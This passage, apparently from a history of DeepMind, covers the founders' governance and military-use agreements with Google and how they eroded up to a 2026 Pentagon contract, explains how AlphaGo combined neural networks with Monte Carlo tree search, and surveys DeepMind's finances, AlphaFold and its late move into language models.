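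On this account, the founders had won a stronger but narrower right than anyone reported in 2014. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* quotes Suleyman explaining in 2017 that the internal board dealt with AGI, which DeepMind thought was 10 to 30 years away. Until then, the agreement apparently left Google free to use everything else DeepMind made. Somebody would also have to decide when a program counted as AGI, and because that decision would shift control from Google to the founders, the founders would have an interest in making it earlier than Google would.

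### The health panel

DeepMind's other board, the Independent Review Panel, was public. In February 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, which was developing a program called Streams to warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition worsened. The work required patients' records, so he recruited the panel, which included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Its members were unpaid and could speak freely in public. Suleyman promised that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services.

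One panel member, Mike Bracken, wanted the powers of a company's non-executive directors. Several people told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed at the request, and that Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly window-dressing. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that its freedom to speak made it more radical than Bracken had expected.

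In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind Health, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without a hospital's consent and that Google could not use the patient data for its other products. The review panel monitoring DeepMind Health could criticise the takeover but not delay it. Google dissolved the panel the following April, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Earlier that month it had also cancelled a new council of outside advisers on AI after an outcry over some of the members. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) notes that the council had lasted barely more than a week.

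### Project Mario

Meanwhile the founders were seeking stronger guarantees in secret talks called Project Mario, which Mallaby's book describes. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the parent company Google had created in 2015) and three independents. Either side would have needed two of the independents to win a vote, so control would have depended on who chose them.

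In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that is written before the contract and is usually not binding. Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive when Page moved up to run Alphabet, objected that AI was central to Google's business. He had a reasonable case. Google could promise DeepMind independence in 2014 without affecting its own products, but by 2016 it was using neural networks in search and speech recognition. Pichai was being asked to keep paying for research that Google depended on while Google held a third of the votes on how to use it.

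The founders' alternative was to leave, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion to support them if they did. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, so it cost about £336 million, or some $430 million, a year to run. At that rate, Hoffman's money would have lasted a little over two years. Google also owned DeepMind's code, so the founders would have had to start again without it or Google's computers.

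A 2018 plan, which later collapsed, included $15 billion of funding over ten years. That was about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss each year. The founders wanted to escape Alphabet's control but needed its money, because very few other organisations could have committed so much.

DeepMind put Suleyman on leave in August 2019, and that December he announced he was moving to a policy job at Google. It later emerged that staff had accused him of bullying and that DeepMind had brought in an outside lawyer to investigate. He apologised and accepted that he had driven people too hard. In 2022 he left Google and started a company, Inflection AI, with Hoffman and another partner, and in 2024 Microsoft hired him to run its consumer AI products.

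In the same month that Suleyman moved to Google, Page stepped down as head of Alphabet and Pichai took over that job too. Hodson had described Page as the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, and as a sympathiser at the highest level. The founders now had to make their case to Pichai, who had objected to it.

Google ended the talks about DeepMind's independence in April 2021. Parmy Olson reported this in the Wall Street Journal, and The Verge summarised the report in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. The founders had suggested a legal structure like a non-profit's because they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were developing. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. DeepMind had lost another £477 million in 2019. Its losses for 2017 and 2019 alone were nearly twice what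 Google probably paid for the company.

DeepMind said publicly that it had explored different structures within Alphabet over the years, and that it still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. But Olson reported that a council made up mostly of senior Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. She did not report what happened to the original ethics board. Even if the 2014 agreement gave the founders firm control of a future AGI, it probably gave them no say over budgets, staff or computers in the meantime. That would explain why they spent years asking for a new structure.

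### The ban on military use

The first public dispute over military work was about Google rather than DeepMind. In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 signed a protest and some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other work for armed forces. The same summer DeepMind and its three founders signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

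As participants describe the 2014 promise, it was part of the terms of the sale and ruled out all military use of DeepMind's technology. Google's principles ruled out only some military uses, and Google could rewrite them whenever it chose. In 2024 TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts. Google replied that the Israeli government contract at the centre of the complaints did not cover military work relevant to weapons.

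In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post announcing the change. The post argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security. Hassabis may well have sincerely changed his mind. General-purpose AI had little military use in 2014, and by 2025 the United States and China were competing over it. But the founders had wanted a ban because they expected the technology to become powerful, so its growing importance to armies was a weak reason to drop the ban.

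By then it was also hard to tell what the 2014 promise covered. Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, and the combined laboratory built Gemini, Google's main family of models, so it was unclear which parts of Gemini were DeepMind's technology.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its contractual limits, and the government designated it a supply chain risk and blacklisted it. OpenAI and Musk's xAI made agreements with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, organised a petition to Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, and about 250 people signed it. Turner describes what followed in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

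Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for a seven-person body to review military contracts. The chief scientist would appoint its members, who could delay a contract for up to ten days. If management overruled them, a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose it, and nobody could dissolve the body without advance notice. On 1 April he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. Turner says he never received an assessment. He was a campaigner telling his own story, and he left out most private conversations, so readers cannot check why the proposal stalled.

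On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signatories included DeepMind staff and more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The next day news broke that Google had signed a deal making its models available on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose".

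According to press reports that Turner quotes, the contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Turner thinks the "should not" wording is not binding. The lack of a veto supports his view, since Google could object to a lawful use that went against that wording but could not stop it.

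Google said it was proud to support national security as part of a broad group of companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). A spokesperson repeated to Reuters that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Next Web reports that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The site distinguishes selling general access to AI from building a specific weapon, but doubts that the distinction means much on classified networks.

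Staff protest had ended Project Maven in 2018 but did not stop the 2026 agreement. The later letter had far fewer signatures, but the greater difference was probably that Google risked more by refusing. In 2018 it lost a contract, while in 2026 it had just seen the government punish a competitor for refusing. Turner resigned, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, did the same in October.

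### Why the promises gave way

The founders had the most leverage before they signed. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook, the higher bidder, would not accept the conditions on military use and oversight. Jaan Tallinn told The Guardian in 2017 that the promised board was part of the appeal of Google's lower offer. He had not seen the negotiations, but as an investor he stood to gain from a higher price. The founders therefore seem to have given up a substantial sum for these terms.

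Five years after the sale, Hodson thought that Hassabis still had influence through the loyalty of his staff and the good publicity his laboratory brought Google. But leaving would have been expensive. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale.

Better drafting would have helped, since none of the reported terms defined AGI or set a penalty for breaking a promise. A stricter contract might have returned some technology to the founders if Google broke its word. But Facebook had refused even the looser terms, and Google may have accepted them partly because they required so little of it at the time. Turner's proposal fixed many of these faults with deadlines and compulsory disclosure, but Google did not adopt it because nobody with enough influence made it do so.

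Personal conflict probably hurt the oversight plans somewhat. The quarrel between Musk and Page can't have helped the first board meeting, and Suleyman's departure removed the founder who had reportedly pressed hardest for the board. But Pichai objected on business grounds and would have done so whoever was negotiating, and the Pentagon agreement came years after Suleyman had left.

The change in Google's incentives explains more. While keeping the promises meant giving up almost nothing, Google could leave DeepMind largely alone, and Hodson found in 2019 that it mostly had. Keeping them meant giving up much more once Google's main products depended on AI and the US government wanted AI too, and by then the founders had nothing comparable to offer in return.

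Some of DeepMind's staff are now seeking union recognition. On 12 November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles recognition disputes, to clear the way for a ballot covering about 1,000 employees. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports the company's reply that it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. A union official said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. If the staff win, the law will require Google to bargain with them over pay, hours and holidays, but not over whom it sells its models to.

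## Go before and after AlphaGo

While DeepMind's founders were negotiating with Google over who should supervise them, some of their researchers were working on the board game Go. In March 2016 their program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world. The team had kept Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Go programmers already favoured, and added neural networks to it, although many accounts present the win as neural networks defeating older kinds of AI.

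### Why a program cannot search every continuation

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

In principle, a program could play perfectly by listing every continuation to the end of the game and working backwards. If each position offers *b* moves and a game lasts *d* moves, there are about *b*ᵈ continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives *b* as about 35 and *d* as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10¹²³ continuations in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go, too many for any computer to list.

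Chess programs such as IBM's Deep Blue get around this by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the position, largely by adding up the values of the pieces. This does not work in Go, where all stones are alike and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which one extra stone can change. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that many researchers had concluded that a program could not learn to score Go positions at all.

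### Monte Carlo tree search

Around 2005, Go programmers began to do without a formula for scoring positions. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain the method they used in their program, Fuego. To judge a position, Fuego plays many games from it to the end, choosing random moves for both sides. If it wins 73% of these random games, or playouts, after move A and 54% after move B, then A is probably better. Both sides play equally badly, so the side with the better position tends to win more often.

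The program records playout results in a tree of positions that starts from the current one. It moves down the tree, choosing a move at each step, and runs a playout from the position it reaches. It then adds one new position to the tree and updates the record of every position on the path with the win or loss. After thousands of repetitions, the tree is deepest along the most promising lines.

Choosing moves on the way down requires a compromise. Like DeepMind's Atari program, a Go program must sometimes try moves that do not look best, because one unlucky playout can make a good move look bad. But trying all moves equally would waste most of its time. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the standard rule, UCT, in 2006. The program takes the move with the highest score:

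> score = win rate + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of times the program has visited the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried this move there, and ln is the natural logarithm. The programmer chooses *c*, here 1, to set how much the program explores.

Suppose the program has won 60 of 100 visits to one move and 6 of 8 visits to another, and has tried nothing else. *N* is 108, and its logarithm is about 4.68. The first move scores 0.60 + √(4.68/100) = 0.82, and the second scores 0.75 + √(4.68/8) = 1.52. The program therefore tries the second move next, and would have to lose 11 playouts in a row with it before going back to the first.

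When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most wins, which here is the first. Eight visits are too few to trust. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a move that won 7 of 10 playouts with one that won 65,000 of 100,000.

Programmers improved the playouts by making them less random. Fuego favoured moves that saved its own stones from immediate capture or captured the opponent's. It also had a list of 3-by-3 patterns, and if the stones around the opponent's last move matched one, it played the reply stored with that pattern. Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs, used a large set of patterns extracted from expert games and learned how much weight to give each. Hand-designed features thus had the same role in Go as in image recognition.

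### Strength and predictions in 2014

On a small 9-by-9 board, the best programs could already compete with professionals. In August 2009, Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on a board of that size. On the full board, the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs. Zen reached amateur 5 dan on the KGS Go server in 2011, according to the online history *Computer Go*. Amateur ranks rise through the kyu grades and then from 1 to 7 dan, while professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan.

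Programs needed a handicap against professionals, meaning extra stones on the board at the start. Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida in 2013 with four. In March 2014, according to the American Go Association, it beat Norimoto Yoda by two and a half points with the same handicap. Yoda joked that he was grateful to the program for easing up at the end. It eased up because Monte Carlo programs count wins and ignore points, so a program that is well ahead will give up territory.

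Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in July 2014 that progress had slowed after rapid gains in the first years. They still believed that adding a little more knowledge to random play would eventually produce programs as good as the best humans, but they gave no date. Their article doesn't mention neural networks.

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away. They cited three works for this, but two are from 2000 and 2002, so a decade had already passed since those forecasts. The third is a 2014 Wired article, whose forecast was much too cautious but not foolish, because a four-stone handicap is a large gap between players and the favoured method was no longer improving quickly.

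In December 2014, two researchers in Edinburgh suggested that Go programs might need pattern recognition to catch up with human experts. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, pointed out that experts see good moves at a glance, while programs made little use of pattern recognition.

### Networks that predicted human moves

Researchers had tried small convolutional networks on Go since the 1990s, and in 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair in Toronto trained one to predict the next move in expert games. A single network could not play well, but it was right about 34% of the time, similar to the 35% that Coulom reported for Crazy Stone's patterns. By 2013 the best method based on hand-designed features had reached 41%.

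Clark and Storkey's eight-layer network correctly predicted 44% of expert moves. The same month Maddison, Sutskever (by then at Google Brain) and two DeepMind researchers, Aja Huang and David Silver, reported 55% with twelve layers. Huang, an amateur 6 dan, got about 52% on the same kind of test. Maddison and colleagues also tested the effect of depth in games against GNU Go, an older program that did not use playouts. A small three-layer network won 3% of its games, and the twelve-layer network won 97%.

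These networks played the move they rated most likely, without looking ahead. One of them won 47% of games against Pachi, a good Monte Carlo program, when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts per move, and 11% when Pachi ran 100,000. A network can predict 55% of expert moves and still lose because it misses one important capture. Maddison and colleagues therefore combined theirs with tree search, and the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

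### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo has two main networks. The policy network gives the probability that a strong player would choose each move, and the value network estimates who will win.

The team first trained the policy network on about 28 million positions from games by strong amateurs on KGS. The best version predicted 57% of moves, but it was slow because it averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it won 69% of games against the standard network, which took less than a tenth of the time. When each was used in AlphaGo's search, the slower network won only 5%, because the search could evaluate far fewer positions.

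The team then improved a copy of the policy network through self-play, using reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made each of the copy's moves slightly more likely after a win and slightly less likely after a loss. Some moves in a won game are bad, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games and, without any search, beat Pachi in 85%.

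The value network was harder to train. The researchers first used the human games and labelled every position with the game's final result. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and have the same label, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training positions.

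Silver and colleagues used both networks inside Monte Carlo tree search. At each step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest score:

> score = average result + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *c* is 5, and results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A move that has won 60 of 100 visits therefore has an average of 0.2. Suppose the program has visited the position 108 times and has never tried one of the other moves. If *P* for that move is 0.4, its bonus is about 20.8, and the program tries it at once. If *P* is 0.001, the bonus is 0.05, and the program does not try it yet. Under UCT, a move with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the program would have to try all 250 or so moves. The policy network thus narrows the search.

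The value network makes the search shallower. When the search reaches a new position, the program averages the network's estimate with the result of one playout. If the network estimates 0.3 and the playout is a win, which counts as 1, the position scores 0.65. The playouts still choose moves using over 100,000 patterns of stones, with weights learned from human games. This method predicts only 24% of expert moves, but it chooses each move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network.

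The search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the one improved by self-play, although the self-play network was the stronger player. The researchers thought this was because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the network to pick a single best one. The self-play network was still useful for producing the value network's training games.

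Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that most of AlphaGo's parts are fairly standard and familiar to students in the class. Combining them was still difficult because the networks were thousands of times slower than the playouts, so the program had to run playouts on ordinary processors while graphics processors evaluated the networks.

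### Results against programs and professionals

Running on one machine with five seconds per move, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen. When it gave them a four-stone handicap, it still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen.

In October 2015 a version of AlphaGo running on many machines played Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan who had won the previous three European championships. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0. Fan won two of the five informal games they also played, which allowed only 30 seconds or so per move. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, so the 5–0 score is fair, but the full record of 8–2 is a better guide to AlphaGo's strength at the time.

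Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. AlphaGo won the match in Seoul 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, and Lee said it had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. DeepMind's engineers found that the policy network, trained on human games, had put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, but the search selected it anyway. In the documentary about the match, Silver says the program "went beyond its human guide".

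Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move of his own, the 78th. Hurley (2025), in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, reports that the team cancelled its sightseeing the next day to look for a bug and found none. Huang later explained that the networks had not rated the move as likely, so the search was not ready for it. A program that narrows its search in this way may barely examine a strong move to which its network gives a low probability.

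### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaGo and had the resulting versions play one another. The table gives their Elo ratings, on a scale where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network (patterns instead) | 2,077 |
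| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with playouts and patterns, no networks | 1,457 |
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1,929 |

The policy network without search was far weaker than Crazy Stone, and so was DeepMind's own search without networks. Combining the two produced a much stronger program than either alone, even before the value network was added. Removing the playouts, the oldest part of the design, lowered the rating by 713 points, more than the 474 lost by removing the value network. Some of these ratings are based on few games, but the main gaps are too large to be chance.

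AlphaGo combined deep neural networks with tree search, as Google said in *AlphaGo*, the blog post announcing the program. Tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, is one of the oldest techniques in AI, and the ratings show that AlphaGo would have lost to commercial programs without it. Hsu (2020) therefore oversimplifies in *AI and Play, Part 2*, an essay for the Computer History Museum, by calling AlphaGo one of the most influential demonstrations that deep learning is superior to symbolic AI.

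AlphaGo's networks received 48 grids of information about each position, including hand-designed features such as how many empty points each group had next to it and whether a common capturing sequence would work. A policy network given little more than the positions of the stones predicted 47.6% of moves instead of 55.4%, and a version of AlphaGo using that network won 15% of its games against the standard one.

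### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, described AlphaGo Zero, a version that no longer needed most of this help. The team dropped the human games and the hand-designed features, and merged the two networks into one. The program kept the tree search and almost the same rule for choosing moves. Researchers still call the method Monte Carlo tree search, though it no longer uses random playouts to judge positions.

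The network started with random weights and learned from the search. If it gave a move a probability of 20%, and the search spent 60% of its visits on that move after 1,600 simulations, training pushed the network's probability towards 60%. Training also pushed the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

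After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training. Learning from human games had helped at first but later limited how well the program could play.

AlphaGo Zero started with the exact rules of Go, a network designed for a square grid and the knowledge that a rotated board is equivalent. It still depended heavily on search. After 40 days of training, a larger version had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes Facebook's public reimplementation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It reports that doubling the search still added about 200 points to the finished program's rating.

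### How far the purchase mattered

According to Google, Silver and Huang started the AlphaGo project in 2013, before the sale, though Silver has put the start at around 2014. He told Communications of the ACM that he was keen to return to Go when he arrived at DeepMind because deep learning looked promising. He had been publishing on Monte Carlo methods for Go since 2007. The project's first idea and its main expertise therefore did not come from Google. In the University of Toronto's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*, Maddison said the project grew in two years from a small-scale one to an industrial one.

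Some of this growth clearly depended on Google. Training the networks took about a month in all on 50 graphics processors, using software that Jeff Dean's group at Google had written to spread training over many machines. Against Fan, AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Against Lee, it used 48 tensor processing units, chips that Google had designed for neural networks and did not yet sell. Two of the 20 researchers on the 2016 paper worked for Google outside DeepMind. One was Sutskever, who had joined when Google bought Hinton's company. The core team grew to about 12 people. DeepMind has not published a budget for AlphaGo, but Google was covering its losses, so the project did not have to earn back its costs from Go.

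Facebook's Go program shows what a rival could do without DeepMind. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), Tian and Zhu trained a twelve-layer network to predict the next three moves, not just the next one, using four graphics processors in a single machine. The network predicted 57.1% of next moves correctly, about the same as DeepMind's best. Tian and Zhu say training took hundreds of rounds of five to six hours each. If that means 200 to 300 rounds, training took between 170 and 300 processor-days, compared with 1,050 for AlphaGo's policy network. The network reached 3 dan on KGS without search and 5 dan with Monte Carlo tree search. The version with search came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016.

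Facebook's program was level with Crazy Stone and Zen, which AlphaGo was beating almost every time. Facebook had plenty of money and computers too, so Google's resources alone cannot explain the gap. The clearest technical difference is the value network, which Facebook's program lacked. At 150 moves a game and three thousandths of a second a move, playing the 30 million games used to train it would take only about 160 processor-days, which Facebook could have managed. However, Facebook's paper had only two authors, while DeepMind had a full team with two years to find out what worked.

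The purchase mattered more for the later versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At 150 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, that is more than nine years of play. Finishing it in three days would take over 1,100 machines running at once, if each handled one game at a time. Very few organisations could have paid for that much computing to play a board game.

Even without Google, other groups would probably have beaten Go professionals within a few years by combining neural networks with tree search. Teams at Edinburgh, Toronto and Facebook had already worked out much of the method, and they could build on existing Monte Carlo programs. Google's support most likely let DeepMind do it first, and it was close to essential for DeepMind's programs to learn the game without human examples as early as 2017.

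## What the deal changed in AI research

The sale freed DeepMind from having to raise money, and until 2023 its researchers could work on almost anything they thought might lead to general intelligence. The deal's effects on other laboratories are harder to identify, because neural networks, computing power and companies' research groups were already growing quickly.

### What Google spent on DeepMind

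DeepMind had about 50 employees when Google bought it and over 1,000 by 2021. It had almost no customers outside Alphabet, Google's parent company. Other Alphabet companies paid for its work, which its accounts record as turnover, and Alphabet covered any loss. DeepMind's costs were therefore roughly its turnover plus any loss, or minus any profit.

| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss | Approximate costs |
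|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | −£282 million | £340 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | −£477 million | £740 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | +£44 million | £780 million |
| 2024 | £1,330 million | +£174 million | £1,160 million |

DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. Its costs rose by about 5% that year, but it made a profit because its turnover more than tripled. DeepMind gave no specific reason for the increase in turnover, so the profit is not evidence that it had found a business of its own.

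Staff were DeepMind's main expense, at £473 million in 2019. Even if it already had 1,000 employees, that is over £470,000 each. Alphabet is widely reported to have spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, well above DeepMind's costs that year. The figure probably refers to a loan of about £1.1 billion, built up over several years, that Alphabet wrote off.

The later accounts are less useful. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) covers only the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, so it omits much of the larger laboratory that Google created in 2023, which had about 6,000 staff by 2025. The forecasting site FutureSearch notes that the accounts for 2019 to 2024 do not give staff numbers, because other Alphabet companies employ the staff and charge DeepMind for their work. Those charges reached £1.01 billion in 2024.

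### Games, neuroscience and proteins

By 2020 DeepMind had published more than a thousand papers, 13 of them in *Nature* or *Science*. Its best-known results came from games. After Go it moved on to StarCraft II, a war game in which players cannot see the whole battlefield. In October 2019 its program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank on the game's public ladder.

DeepMind drew ideas from neuroscience and sometimes did research in it. In 2018 DeepMind and University College London reported training a network to keep track of its position in a simulated room from its speed and direction. Although nobody had designed them to, some of the network's units became active at points that formed a regular pattern of triangles, much like the "grid cells" that help rats find their way.

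DeepMind started work on proteins in 2016. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's program, AlphaFold, predicts the shape partly by comparing versions of the protein from many species. If a change at position 20 usually comes with a change at position 85, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit without a matching change in the other.

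DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in an international contest to predict protein structures in 2018, and it was the most accurate for 25 of 43 proteins. A redesigned version in 2020 was about as accurate as laboratory methods on many proteins. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. In 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for the work.

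AlphaFold is the best argument that Google's money changed science. The project ran for four years without a product, and Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* credits Google's cash with giving DeepMind's scientists that kind of freedom. But others could do similar work once they knew it was possible. In July 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington released a program that was nearly as accurate after seeing little more than an outline of DeepMind's method. This suggests the money gave DeepMind a lead of perhaps a few years.

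### Why DeepMind was late to language models

Today's language models are based on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers outside DeepMind published in 2017. Earlier language networks usually read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary, so a detail from the first sentence could be lost by the tenth. In a transformer, every word can draw directly on the others through a calculation called attention.

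In "the cup hit the shelf and it broke", for example, the network has to connect "it" with the right object. It scores the other words for relevance to "it". Suppose "cup" scores 2, "shelf" scores 0 and the rest score so low that they hardly count. The program raises e to the power of each score, giving 7.4 and 1, and divides each result by their total to get weights of 88% and 12%. It then updates the numbers that represent "it" with a mixture that is 88% "cup" and 12% "shelf". In training, the network learns how to score the words.

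The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 words needs about a million and one of 2,000 words needs four million. Koch and Peterson (2024) treat this as a drawback of the design in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research. But a graphics processor can run the comparisons at the same time, whereas the older networks had to finish one word before starting the next. Training also needs no labelled examples, because any text shows which word comes next.

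DeepMind used a transformer in AlphaStar to keep track of the units on the battlefield, and the 2020 version of AlphaFold used attention to compare positions in a protein. But DeepMind was later than OpenAI to train a very large transformer on text. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, in 2020. DeepMind did not describe Gopher, its own model with 280 billion weights, until December 2021.

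A Huxiu essay attributes the delay to Hassabis's low opinion of language models. It contrasts him with Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI, who thought that compression is intelligence, meaning that a program can predict text well only if it has captured something about the world the text describes. The essayist works at a Chinese AI laboratory and wrote the piece in August 2026, when the outcome was already clear.

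Hassabis also had reasonable grounds for his choice. DeepMind's founders thought intelligence meant acting and learning from the results, and a program that only predicts text does not act. DeepMind had already built AlphaGo using reinforcement learning. Google Brain was working on language, and DeepMind did not need a product to sell because Google paid its costs.

DeepMind helped develop one of the main methods used to train ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. People ranked several answers to the same question, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce answers that would rank highly. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg, had published an early version of this method in 2017, after testing it on Atari games and simulated robots.

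Once DeepMind took up language models, it quickly made an important contribution. In 2022 its researchers trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best use of a fixed computing budget. They concluded that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text. Their new model, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on nearly five times as much text. It took about the same computing power to train as Gopher and performed better.

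### The 2023 merger and the 2026 reorganisation

ChatGPT alarmed Google because people might use it instead of a search engine. Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, which made a factual mistake in its first advertisement. Alphabet lost more than $100 billion in market value. Google then had two laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, training large language models separately, with computers and staff divided between them. In April 2023 it merged them as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, as chief scientist.

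The merger ended the founders' long attempt to make DeepMind more independent, but it also put one of them in charge of Google's most important AI products. The arrangement worked well for a while. In late 2025 the laboratory's Gemini 3 model outperformed its competitors, and OpenAI declared its own code red.

The lead did not last. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines. An engineer told her that in 2025 Google had focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on programs that write code. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer and co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026, and Jumper left for Anthropic the same week.

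On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Google did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked on the Atari program, took over in California and reports to Sundar Pichai.

Dean left the same day to start a company called Discovery Loop with three well-known colleagues, including Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that Google will invest in the company and supply its computing power. Dean told The New York Times that an independent company could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted Google to give them much the same freedom.

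An engineer at DeepMind told Nolan that Hassabis's change of job was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" towards absorption by Google. The engineers she quotes were anonymous and unhappy. Google told her that the laboratory would keep its own leaders and its freedom in research, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. It also said it was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro and already working on its next generation of models.

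### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its first chairmen were Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk. Sutskever left Google to lead its research. Its first announcement described it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

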